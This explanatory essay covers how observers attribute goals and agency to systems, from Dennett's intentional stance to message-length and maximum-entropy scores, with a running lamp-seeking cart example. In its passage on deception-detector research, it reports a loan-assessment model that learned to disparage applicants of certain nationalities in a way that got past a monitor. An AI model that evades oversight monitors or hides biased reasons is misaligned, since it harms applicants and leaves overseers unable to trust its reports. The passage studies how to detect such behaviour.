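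The richer a system's connections to the world, the fewer interpretations of it are workable. Dennett imagines giving a thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. Each addition makes the device less suitable for any job except heating rooms. Eventually only one interpretation is workable in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

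*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) uses a vending machine to show how the meaning of a device's internal state can depend on its surroundings. An American drinks machine enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Some worthless metal slugs produce the same state, and we call those cases errors. Suppose the machine goes to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins match U.S. quarters in weight, size and metal. It works exactly as before, but it now detects balboas, and accepting a U.S. quarter is an error. According to Dennett, its first acceptance of a balboa is correct if somebody selected the machine for that job, and means nothing if the machine arrived by accident.

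The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted this about vending machines, because he thought artifacts get their meaning only from people. On that view, the cart with the jammed sensor has two goals, one from its builder, who wanted it at the lamp, and one from its owner, who wanted it in cell 5. Fodor thought people were different. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Fodor would insist that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether Jones believes it is a horse or a schmorse. Dennett thinks the same rules of interpretation apply to Jones and the vending machine.

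### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six pictures to explain how beliefs and desires can be real without being objects in the head. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all as black and white bars, but added different amounts of random error. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 900 positions, so the list takes about 90 bits. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars saves nothing.

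For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if the data has a description shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. Naming a picture "F" and sending that one letter doesn't count, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 black or white dots would need names 900 bits long. Later researchers have used this idea to score goals numerically.

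Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on each new dot by assuming simple bars and allowing for frequent errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich, because Brown makes fewer mistakes while Jones calculates faster and can place more bets. Which pattern is better depends on the cost of errors and the time available, and Dennett sees no reason why one of them has to be wrong.

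### When two attributions predict equally well

In a more troubling example, Brown and Jones interpret the behavior of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. Dennett replies that Jones may have been right equally often in their other disagreements, and that each can treat his own failed predictions as noise. If both do equally well in the long run, and neither can use these successes to improve, there need not be a deeper fact that settles which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs.

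The cart can produce the same kind of tie. Suppose an observer records 100 runs. In 80 of them the lamp is in cell 5, and the cart stops there every time. In the other 20 the lamp is elsewhere, and the cart goes to the lamp ten times and to cell 5 ten times, in no discernible order. L and F each predict 90 runs correctly.

An observer could predict the cart's behavior better than with either L or F by expecting cell 5 whenever the lamp is there and giving even odds otherwise. But this description gives no reason to prefer L or F. It describes a cart that goes to the lamp on some runs and to cell 5 on others, which fits Dennett's view that neither has to be the cart's real goal.

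The philosopher Davidson also thought that interpretation leaves some choices open, but he considered them harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. The comparison fits utility functions that differ only in their zero and unit, but it doesn't fit L and F, which predict different results in 20 of the 100 runs. Dennett therefore rejects the comparison and accepts a more radical kind of indeterminacy.

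That doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. Someone defending a bad one soon needs ridiculous excuses, such as that Ella thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates. Dennett also expects serious ties between interpretations of people to be rare in practice. He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with codes, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. The cart's behavior is like a very short message, so the comparison gives less reason to expect ties to be rare there.

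### Causes inside the system

Fodor's realism, by contrast, holds that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain that cause behavior, though behavior reflects them imperfectly. On this view, the correct attribution is the one that matches those structures, even if another predicts behavior just as well.

Either of two internal mechanisms could have produced the 100 runs. In the first, the controller aims for the lamp, but a faulty sensor sometimes reports the lamp in cell 5, so ten trips to cell 5 were mistakes. In the second, the controller aims for cell 5, but a stray signal from the lamp sometimes overwrites that target, so ten trips to the lamp were mistakes. Repairing the sensor would send the first cart to the lamp every time, and blocking the signal would send the second to cell 5 every time. For a cart like this, the realist seems to be right that the two interpretations describe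 a real difference, even though they fit the runs equally well.

Dennett replies that a close look at Ella's brain might reveal her decision in advance, but that anyone who looks has left the intentional stance. That won't satisfy someone who has to repair the cart. A better reply is that there may be no matching structure to find. Dennett produced another set of bars from dots scattered around five centers by repeatedly picking a small window and giving all its dots the majority color. Sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step contained instructions for drawing a bar. A cart's behavior could likewise come from many small reflexes, none of which represents a destination.

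Dennett expected some version of Fodor's theory, that brains store beliefs in a language-like code, to prove correct. But he objected to assuming that it must be true because the intentional stance works. Whether a system contains such a structure has to be investigated.

### Charity and natural contents

If inner causes are unavailable or unclear, an observer can limit the interpretations they consider. Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis both asked how to interpret someone from scratch. Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to infer his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behavior. Lewis's interpreter may also use what happens in Karl's brain or, in the case of the cart, inside its controller.

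Davidson relied on the principle of charity, which favors interpretations that make someone's beliefs mostly true and their attitudes reasonably coherent. This principle rules out the reversed pair, in which the cart hates the lamp and always picks the worst option. Charity is a good example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

The principle of charity can also favor the wrong goal. L explains the behavior of the cart with the jammed sensor only if we add a false belief about the lamp, while M needs no false belief. Charity therefore favors M, even though the controller is trying to reach the lamp. Only an observer who knows about the jam has a reason to attribute the false belief.

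Lewis later added a preference for *natural* contents, which are built from properties that mark real similarities between things. Someone could claim that the cart's goal is to be at the lamp until the end of 2030 and in cell 0 after that. This fits every run so far and makes the cart rational and well informed, so charity can't exclude it. Lewis's rule does, because the goal joins two unrelated conditions at an arbitrary date. The rule doesn't help much with L and F, because being at a lamp and being in a certain place are both fairly ordinary goals. It also depends on some properties really being more natural than others, and an observer who doubts this will see the rule as only a preference for familiar descriptions.

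### Whether goals depend on the observer

An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to mention its beliefs. If beliefs exist only for observers who need them, the thermostat would have beliefs for a novice but not for the engineer. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point by imagining Martians who can predict human behavior entirely from physics. To the Martians, people would have no beliefs.

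Dennett answers that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success is an objective fact. A Martian who could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors would still miss a real pattern if it didn't see that countless other movements could have placed the same order. This is a good answer to the claim that goals are purely imaginary, but it doesn't make the choice between two real patterns objective. Dennett says that choice is up to the observer to make on practical grounds.

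Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency. They start with four conditions for being an agent and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of them:

1. An agent has a boundary. If a person is using a stick, an observer may draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick.
2. An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, while a wall falling to a wrecking ball doesn't. But a causal model can give different answers depending on which variables it contains.
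3. An agent has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20, so an observer needs a principle for excluding meaningless goals.
4. An agent adapts to its inputs. The lamp-seeking cart changes direction when someone moves the lamp, which may count as adapting. It also follows the same fixed policy throughout, which may count as not adapting.

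Together, these choices form a *reference frame*, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. If their premises are right, the question "is the cart an agent?" is incomplete until someone specifies the frame. They don't formally define a frame or prove their claim.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that observers have to make them. Some frames may be better than others, and they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard, though they leave open how to choose. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but once we choose the ground as the frame, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once an observer treats the controller as the system and considers only L, F and M, the observer has no further say in how well each predicts the cart's response to moving the lamp or the start.

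### Interpreting language models

Chalmers wants to apply radical interpretation, the project of interpreting Karl from scratch, to AI in order to achieve *thought logging*, an automatic record of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. A log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and the goal of making that move. Researchers have an advantage over Lewis's interpreter because they really can know nearly everything about a model's computations.

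Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to identify its goals. Activity for "kill" and "humans" could accompany either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a model might represent a war as something it expects or something it wants. Researchers have trained classifiers to read the position of pieces from inside a model that plays the board game Othello, and have changed its moves by altering that internal record. But they need to know where the pieces are to train such a classifier, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

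Much of this work can go ahead without deciding whether language models have minds. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes them as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", states that we can attribute by interpreting behavior. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers applies the interpretivist definition of belief to a new term, without claiming that it captures real belief. The new term doesn't break ties, because two equally good interpretations of a model's behavior are equally good accounts of its quasi-desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which gives an interpreter more evidence.

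Chalmers also argues that the system we are interpreting is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. An observer who considers the whole model might therefore attribute different goals from one who considers a single conversation.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the label depends on both what the model believes and what it wants. If a model says something false, it may know the truth and want to mislead, or it may be mistaken and want to inform. Knowing the model's beliefs would help an observer infer its goal, and vice versa, but observers usually know neither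 in advance.

Common test methods can make it harder to tell what a model believes or is trying to do. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements may still be honest. Other prompts ask it to play a deceptive character, so when it deceives, it may just be following instructions. Smith and colleagues consider attributing beliefs and goals to current language models difficult at best and possibly underdetermined at worst.

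Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write critically about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say that confirming this would take further investigation. One possible test is to tell the model that the monitor is off. A model that was hiding its reasons might start to mention nationality, while one with only a reflex would probably write the same summaries as before.

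## Scoring descriptions by length and prediction

The *message-length criterion* applies Dennett's test for real patterns to goals. An observer attributes a goal to a system when naming the goal shortens the total description of what the system does, and chooses the goal that shortens it most.

The description has two parts. The first names the goal, and the second records whatever the goal fails to predict. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) gives the general rule, known as *minimum description length*, which is to choose the explanation θ of the data x with the smallest total

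L(θ) + L(x | θ), where L(x | θ) ≈ −log₂ P(x | θ).

The first term is the length of the explanation. The second term is small when the explanation assigned a high probability to what happened. An ideal code uses 1 bit for a result that had a probability of 1/2 and 6.6 bits for one with a probability of 0.01.

Suppose someone puts the lamp in a random cell before each of 20 runs. The cart stops at the lamp in 19 of them, and three of its stops are in cell 5. We assume that L and F each take 20 bits to name, and that each gives its target cell a probability of 0.94 and every other cell 0.01.

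| Description | Bits to name it | Bits for the results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of stopping cells | 0 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| L: be at the lamp | 20 | 8.3 | 28.3 |
| F: be in cell 5 | 20 | 113.2 | 133.2 |
| H: make exactly these results happen | More than 56.1 | 0 | More than 56.1 |

L halves the length of the description. It saves 2.7 bits on each successful run, so after eight such runs the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to name L. H never produces a net saving, because naming it means listing the results. F is worse than no explanation. If the lamp had stayed in cell 5, L and F would have predicted every run equally well, and the observer would have had to choose the one with the shorter name.

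### Hanson's question and Yudkowsky's reply

In a comment on *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, we might explain any behavior as optimizing some preferences. He found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky replied that a Bayesian should believe a system is optimizing exactly when the shortest message about it would describe its preferences. Beliefs about the preferences have to predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. The problem is rare because most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for much longer than the time between our observations, and similar things, such as people, often have similar preferences. An observer can therefore describe the preferences once and use that description many times.

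The post's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose opponent can predict its victory far more easily than its moves. By contrast, predicting where the balls will stop after a billiard shot normally requires working out what happens along the way.

*Measuring Optimization Power*, from the following month, describes in more detail how inferring an optimizer uses up evidence. An observer uses some to establish that the optimizer exists, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. These inferences must predict the remaining evidence well enough to make up for the evidence used. The description in terms of goals must also do better than every description that doesn't mention them. Yudkowsky expects it to do so when we can disturb a system so much that we can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow range of final results.

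Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected that the measure of optimization power Yudkowsky proposed in the first post can give a very simple program an enormous score, because a tiny target in a huge space can be very easy to hit if the whole space slopes toward it. Yudkowsky answered that how hard a problem is and how narrow its target is are separate questions, and that whether to call something an optimization process depends on whether it reaches the same goal on many occasions and from many starting points. A ball that always rolls to the bottom of a valley passes that test, but the comparison with mechanical descriptions excludes it, because the slope of the valley is enough to predict where the ball will go.

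### The twitching robot and the laptop

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez applies the criterion to Shah's twitching robot. One program could predict the robot's behavior by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the one that maximizes a utility function constructed to fit the robot's behavior. The second program would be longer and would predict no better, so Fernandez concludes that the robot isn't goal-directed. A more complicated pattern of twitches would lengthen the first program, but Fernandez expects it to remain shorter than the second.

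Fernandez gives "best description" two meanings. It may be the description a particular observer can use most efficiently. For example, someone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move by hand, but would usually do better to think about how to win. Or it may be the shortest program that predicts the system.

Shah replied that this conception of goals is too broad to support an argument about AI risk. For many people without technical expertise, including some of Shah's relatives, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but Shah didn't think this gave them reason to worry that their laptops would take over the world. Another participant answered that the definition is meant to include mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that danger grows with the optimization power in the best model of the system.

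The laptop is a problem mainly for the first meaning, because a relative's best model depends on what the relative knows about computers, while the length of the shortest program does not. But no general method can find the shortest program, so in practice observers compare the descriptions they have thought of.

Another comment in the thread raises a practical difficulty with testing whether a proposed AI design is best modeled as a utility maximizer. Someone would have to work out how the system would behave and compare that with many possible maximizers, and by then they could probably just check whether it deceives anyone. This makes the criterion less useful for forecasting what an unbuilt system will do, but the problem matters less for the cart, because the observer has already recorded its behavior.

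### Agents and devices in a small grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison into a calculation. It describes a *device* directly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. A system can be easier to describe as an agent even if it only reacts. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at Go". The two kinds of description are about equally simple for Dennett's thermostat and for the cart, which we can describe as moving toward the lamp or as wanting to be at it.

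In their experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The experimenter chooses its moves, and the method calculates how probable those moves are under each kind of description:

- A device responds to what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations, and choosing one of four moves for each gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices.
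- An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best move toward that balloon most of the time and makes random mistakes the rest of the time.

The observer doesn't have to guess which device or agent it is. Instead, the method averages the probability of the run over all the devices, and separately over all the agents. These averages are called *mixtures*:

M_d(run) = Σ w_d × P(run | device d)

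M_g(run) = Σ w_u × P(run | agent with goal u)

The weights w in each mixture add up to 1, and each of the four goals has a weight of 1/4. The device mixture's predictions change during the run based on the triangle's moves. The first time the triangle faces a situation, every move has a probability of 1/4. If it turns left, the probability of left in that situation rises to 2/5, and a second left turn raises it to 3/6. The agent mixture averages over every possible rate of mistakes, so nobody has to specify the triangle's skill in advance.

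If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | run) = M_g(run) / (M_d(run) + M_g(run)).

The table gives the *negative log likelihood* of four runs under each mixture, which is −ln of their probability under that mixture. This is a message length in units of about 1.44 bits, so lower is better. A difference of one point between two mixtures changes the odds between them by a factor of about 2.7.

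| Run | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The circling triangle is much easier to describe as a device than as an agent. On the straight run, the odds favor the agent description by about 940 to 1. They also favor it on the 66-step run, even though the triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and reacting to the nearest cell would seldom get the triangle there. Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. The device description was again much shorter, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

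The random run shows why an observer should also compare both descriptions with a plain list of the moves. With four equally likely moves, listing 100 of them takes 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is shorter than the description from either mixture. The method still reports a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that every system is one or the other.

### A triangle that changes its mind

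In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns toward the green one before reaching the first. If every agent has to keep one goal for the whole run, the agent mixture scores 92.1 and the device mixture 64.5, so the device description wins. When Orseau and colleagues allow agents to switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent score falls to 30.3 and the agent description wins.

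An objective that can change at any time can explain almost anything, so the switching model adds to the description's length for each change. A switch at step t adds at most about ln(t + 1) + ln 4, which is 4.4 at step 20. A switch that explains a long stretch of purposeful movement still makes the description shorter overall. An explanation with a new goal at every step would be longer than a list of the moves, since each listed move adds only ln 4, or about 1.4.

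### What a wider choice of targets costs

The agent description still wins on the straight run if the observer allows many more goals. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted target cells instead of four, including the four balloons. Each balloon's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/100, a factor of 25. The probability that the agent mixture gives the run can fall by at most that factor, because the new goals can only add to it. The agent score therefore rises by at most ln 25, or about 3.2, from 11.3 to 14.5. The device score is still 18.2, so the odds favor the agent description by at least 37 to 1. The observer would have to allow about 3,800 equally weighted goals before the increase in score could cancel the original lead.

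This is how a prior penalizes a target chosen after the fact. If an observer is ready to accept any of 100 cells as the goal, the description's length must include the information needed to specify one of them, even if the choice seems obvious once the triangle has stopped there.

The penalty for specifying a goal becomes prohibitive when the objective scores exact sequences of moves. A 25-step run has 4²⁵ possible sequences. If each is a possible goal with equal weight, specifying the one that occurred adds 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, to the score, exactly as much as listing the moves would. For the circling triangle, that is nearly twice the device score of 18.0. The 1-and-0 objective still fits perfectly, but its score now includes the information needed to specify the sequence.

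The length penalty applies only if the observer fixes the candidates and their weights before seeing the run. Otherwise the observer could make the final cell the only candidate, as under the end-state rule, and naming it would add nothing to the description's length.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues leave out the devices and measure how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing would. For each average level of success that a system could achieve on a utility function U, they find the *maximum-entropy* policy, the most random policy that achieves that level. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does, and it lets incompetent systems have goals too.

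The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy π is then

MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π* is any of the maximum-entropy policies for U, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The formula takes the score at the level of competence that best predicts the system's choices and subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

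Suppose the mouse in the paper's example goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The best maximum-entropy policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

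We can use the same calculation to compare L and F. Suppose the cart in cell 2 must choose between left and right, and it always goes toward the lamp, which is in cell 0 or cell 5.

| How often the lamp is in cell 5 | Score for L | Score for F |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 |

F gets a positive score in the second row only because the lamp is usually in cell 5. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the situations the system encounters, so a spurious goal can score well if it correlates with the true one in those situations.

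They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If the cart's choices make no difference to U, all its policies have the same average success. The most random of them is the uniform policy, which predicts exactly as well as guessing, so the difference is zero. The cart therefore scores zero for the goal of having the sun rise, whereas a rule based only on success would count that goal as a perfect match because the sun always rises.

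A system that always avoids something can score as highly as one that always seeks it. The cart in the table has the same score for "be away from the lamp" as for L, because the formula allows for a system that does as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Like the usual reply to reversed planners and rewards, this assumes that systems tend to succeed at their goals.

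### Goals that score too well

If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class has to exclude functions defined over the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for "take exactly these actions". For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative. They define utility over other variables, such as the states the system reaches.

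Even then, the wrong goal may score highest. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, while wind sometimes pushed it toward the cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four and tested the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies could do well at it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

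The measure can also favor means over ends. Suppose the cart goes to the lamp only because the light charges its battery, and its movements affect the battery in no other way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result, being at the lamp, as for the final one, a charged battery. This helps with detecting goals, because an observer doesn't have to look far into the future to find evidence of one, but it is less useful for choosing between them, since the system's final goal may never score higher than the steps that lead to it.

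### Kosoy's penalty for complicated goals

MacDermott and colleagues mention another way to exclude goals tailored to the behavior, which is to penalize complicated utility functions. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that does this. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs and some utility function U such that every policy that does at least as well by U has

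complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the beliefs + complexity of U + g.

The score is therefore high if the behavior is hard to specify directly but the goal and beliefs behind it are simple. Suppose a system plays a game, and the simplest policy that plays as well as it does has a complexity of 5,000 bits. If the goal of winning and accurate beliefs about the game take 300 bits in total, the score is 4,700. The 1-and-0 objective would also justify the policy, but it contains the whole policy, so it takes about 5,000 bits itself and scores about zero.

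Ordinary description length can't provide this gap, because the phrase "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a description of the policy, and it is only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs. Kosoy therefore counts computing time and memory as part of complexity, so that finding the best policy by brute force adds to the complexity. Kosoy later concluded that a version that ignores computing time and memory also works, but in that version no computable policy can be perfectly goal-directed.

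Kosoy conjectured that a high score also identifies the goal well enough for choosing actions. Under this conjecture, if two combinations of goal and beliefs both give a policy a high enough score, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. This would limit the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. However, Kosoy has since said that the formal statement is probably false, although some other version might hold.

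*Goals and short descriptions* compares the complexity of the reward function with the size of the environment. In a maze where only the exit gives a good reward, the reward function only has to recognize the exit, so the same function works in a much larger maze, while a list of turns would have to grow. L likewise stays the same length in a corridor of 7,000 cells, but so does "always move right", which describes a system without referring to a goal. A short description is therefore evidence of a goal only if no equally short device description predicts as well.

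### Dependence on the language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Fernandez replies that any two programming languages disagree about how goal-directed a system is by at most an additive constant, but that constant can still decide a close case. The agent description of the straight run leads by about ten bits, so it would lose if describing a planner took a dozen more bits in another language.

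More data can outweigh a fixed constant only if the descriptions make different predictions, but a sensible pair of planner and reward always makes the same predictions as its reversed version.

More data is less help in deciding whether the system is an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the devices include every possible program, some of them contain an interpreter for agents, which is a program that takes a goal and plans for it. The best device description is then at most the length of that interpreter longer than the agent description, however long the run. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which weakens this limit. But the scheme doesn't penalize agents for the computing time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. The method's verdict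 therefore depends partly on that adjustment.

McGregor and colleagues question whether this method can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. Their doubt is a good objection to a yes-or-no verdict, but Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system fits both kinds of description and treat the probability as relative to the observer. The interpreter also doesn't bias a comparison between two goals, because L and F need the same planner and its length cancels out. Each run in which they predict different results then adds evidence for one of them. The message-length criterion therefore seems more dependable for choosing between goals than for deciding whether a system has one.

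### Dependence on the candidates

A scoring method can't find a goal that isn't among its candidates. If the triangle had gone straight to an empty corner, the method with only the four balloons as candidate goals might well have classified it as a device. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness and advise treating a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about a goal. A low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables.

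The obvious response is to include more candidates. With equal weights, doubling their number requires at most one more bit. But the number of bits grows quickly once candidates can combine several features. Thirty yes-or-no features allow over a billion combinations, and naming one takes 30 bits. An observer can give simpler goals more weight, but then has to decide which features are simple, so the choice of language matters again.

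### No cheese, a black hole and finer goals

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG on several awkward cases, including a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at obtaining cheese there, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. This mouse scores zero by the theorem about goals that a system can't affect. They reply that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get on this grid, so technically all behaviors are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but the score measures evidence in excess of guessing, and zero is correct for every behavior because there is no such evidence here.

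In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem applies, because a modeler could represent the mouse's moves as leading to different states with the same utility. They are right about the theorem, which requires the model to contain no causal path from the decision to the utility. But the definition still gives zero, because every policy has the same average success and the uniform policy is again the most random. The modeler's choices matter if the utility differs between the two routes, for example because the mouse prefers to arrive later.

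Two mice that react to each other pose a more practical problem. MEG models one system at a time and treats everything else as part of the environment. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the modeler needs game theory, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves raise the possibility that a failure to measure a goal shows only that the model is inadequate, which seems right here.

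Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection is about how specifically to describe a goal. They ask, for example, which cheese the mouse is after. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. Someone can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to tell the two versions apart without precise definitions.

The message-length criterion partly answers this by accepting an added condition only if it saves more bits in encoding the runs than it takes to state. Suppose that changing L to "be at the lamp while it is lit" adds 5 bits. As long as the lamp is on, both goals predict the same runs, so the observer should keep the shorter one, but should not treat this as evidence that the light doesn't matter. Suppose someone then switches off the lamp in cell 0 and starts the cart in cell 2. L still gives cell 0 a probability of 0.94. Under the longer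 goal, the cart has no reason to prefer any cell, so each gets 1/7. If the cart stays in cell 2, encoding that result takes 6.6 bits under L and 2.8 under the longer goal, so two such runs save more than the 5 bits added. If the cart goes to the dark lamp instead, the total message length under the longer goal exceeds that under L by even more.

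## Testing rival goals by intervention and by looking inside

Switching off the lamp separates "be at the lamp" from "be at the lamp while it is lit" because the two goals predict different results for that run. An observer can plan a separating test for other goals in the same way:

1. List the candidate goals.
2. Find a change for which they predict different behavior.
3. Check that the system can still do what each candidate requires and has the information to do it.
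4. Make the change and see which prediction comes true.

The third step is easy to skip. When someone moves the lamp to cell 0 and starts the cart in cell 2, a stop in cell 5 counts against L only if the sensor works. If the cart stays in cell 2, L, F and M all seem wrong, but a lamp-seeking cart that can't reverse would also stay there.

For this first intervention, the observer should therefore drive the cart left by remote control to test the motor, and read the sensor's output to confirm that it gives the lamp's position as cell 0. If the cart passes both checks and still goes to cell 5, the observer can drop L. The observer then needs a second intervention to separate F from M, with the lamp back in cell 5 and the cart starting in cell 0. The cart will need five moves instead of three to reach cell 5, so the observer should first check that the battery will last.

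A single run that starts with both the lamp and the cart in cell 0 would also separate the three goals, since L predicts that the cart ends in cell 0, F in cell 5 and M in cell 3. But a cart with a dead battery would also stay in cell 0, so this run couldn't distinguish it from a cart that seeks the lamp.

Choosing a change that puts the predictions far apart also helps. A lamp-seeking cart that always stops one cell short would stop in cell 5 if the lamp were in cell 6, as F predicts. If the lamp were in cell 0, the cart would stop in cell 1, which neither F nor M predicts.

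### Changing what actions do

Another kind of intervention changes the consequences of a system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

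In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse now slips three times out of four. A mouse that wants cheese should choose left in either case, as long as it has had a chance to learn about the change.

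The criterion requires a change of policy, so a cart with a fixed program doesn't meet it just by turning around when someone moves the lamp. If an engineer swaps the wires so that "right" moves the cart left, this cart keeps pressing "right" and drives away from the lamp. It therefore isn't an agent under the criterion, even though L predicted its behavior in every run before the swap. A cart that relearned what each button does would qualify.

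Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that a trained network whose weights no longer change usually fails the test, but the training process passes.

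A reflex also fails this test. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, and the leg would still kick even if the person knew each kick would cost them $10. The person passes, because they would avoid the tap. Natural selection might have produced a different reflex if kicking had had different effects, so the reflex together with its evolutionary history may pass too.

This makes the criterion a strict guide to which systems have goals. I find it more useful for separating ends from means. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness score could not do that for a cart that seeks the lamp to charge its battery.

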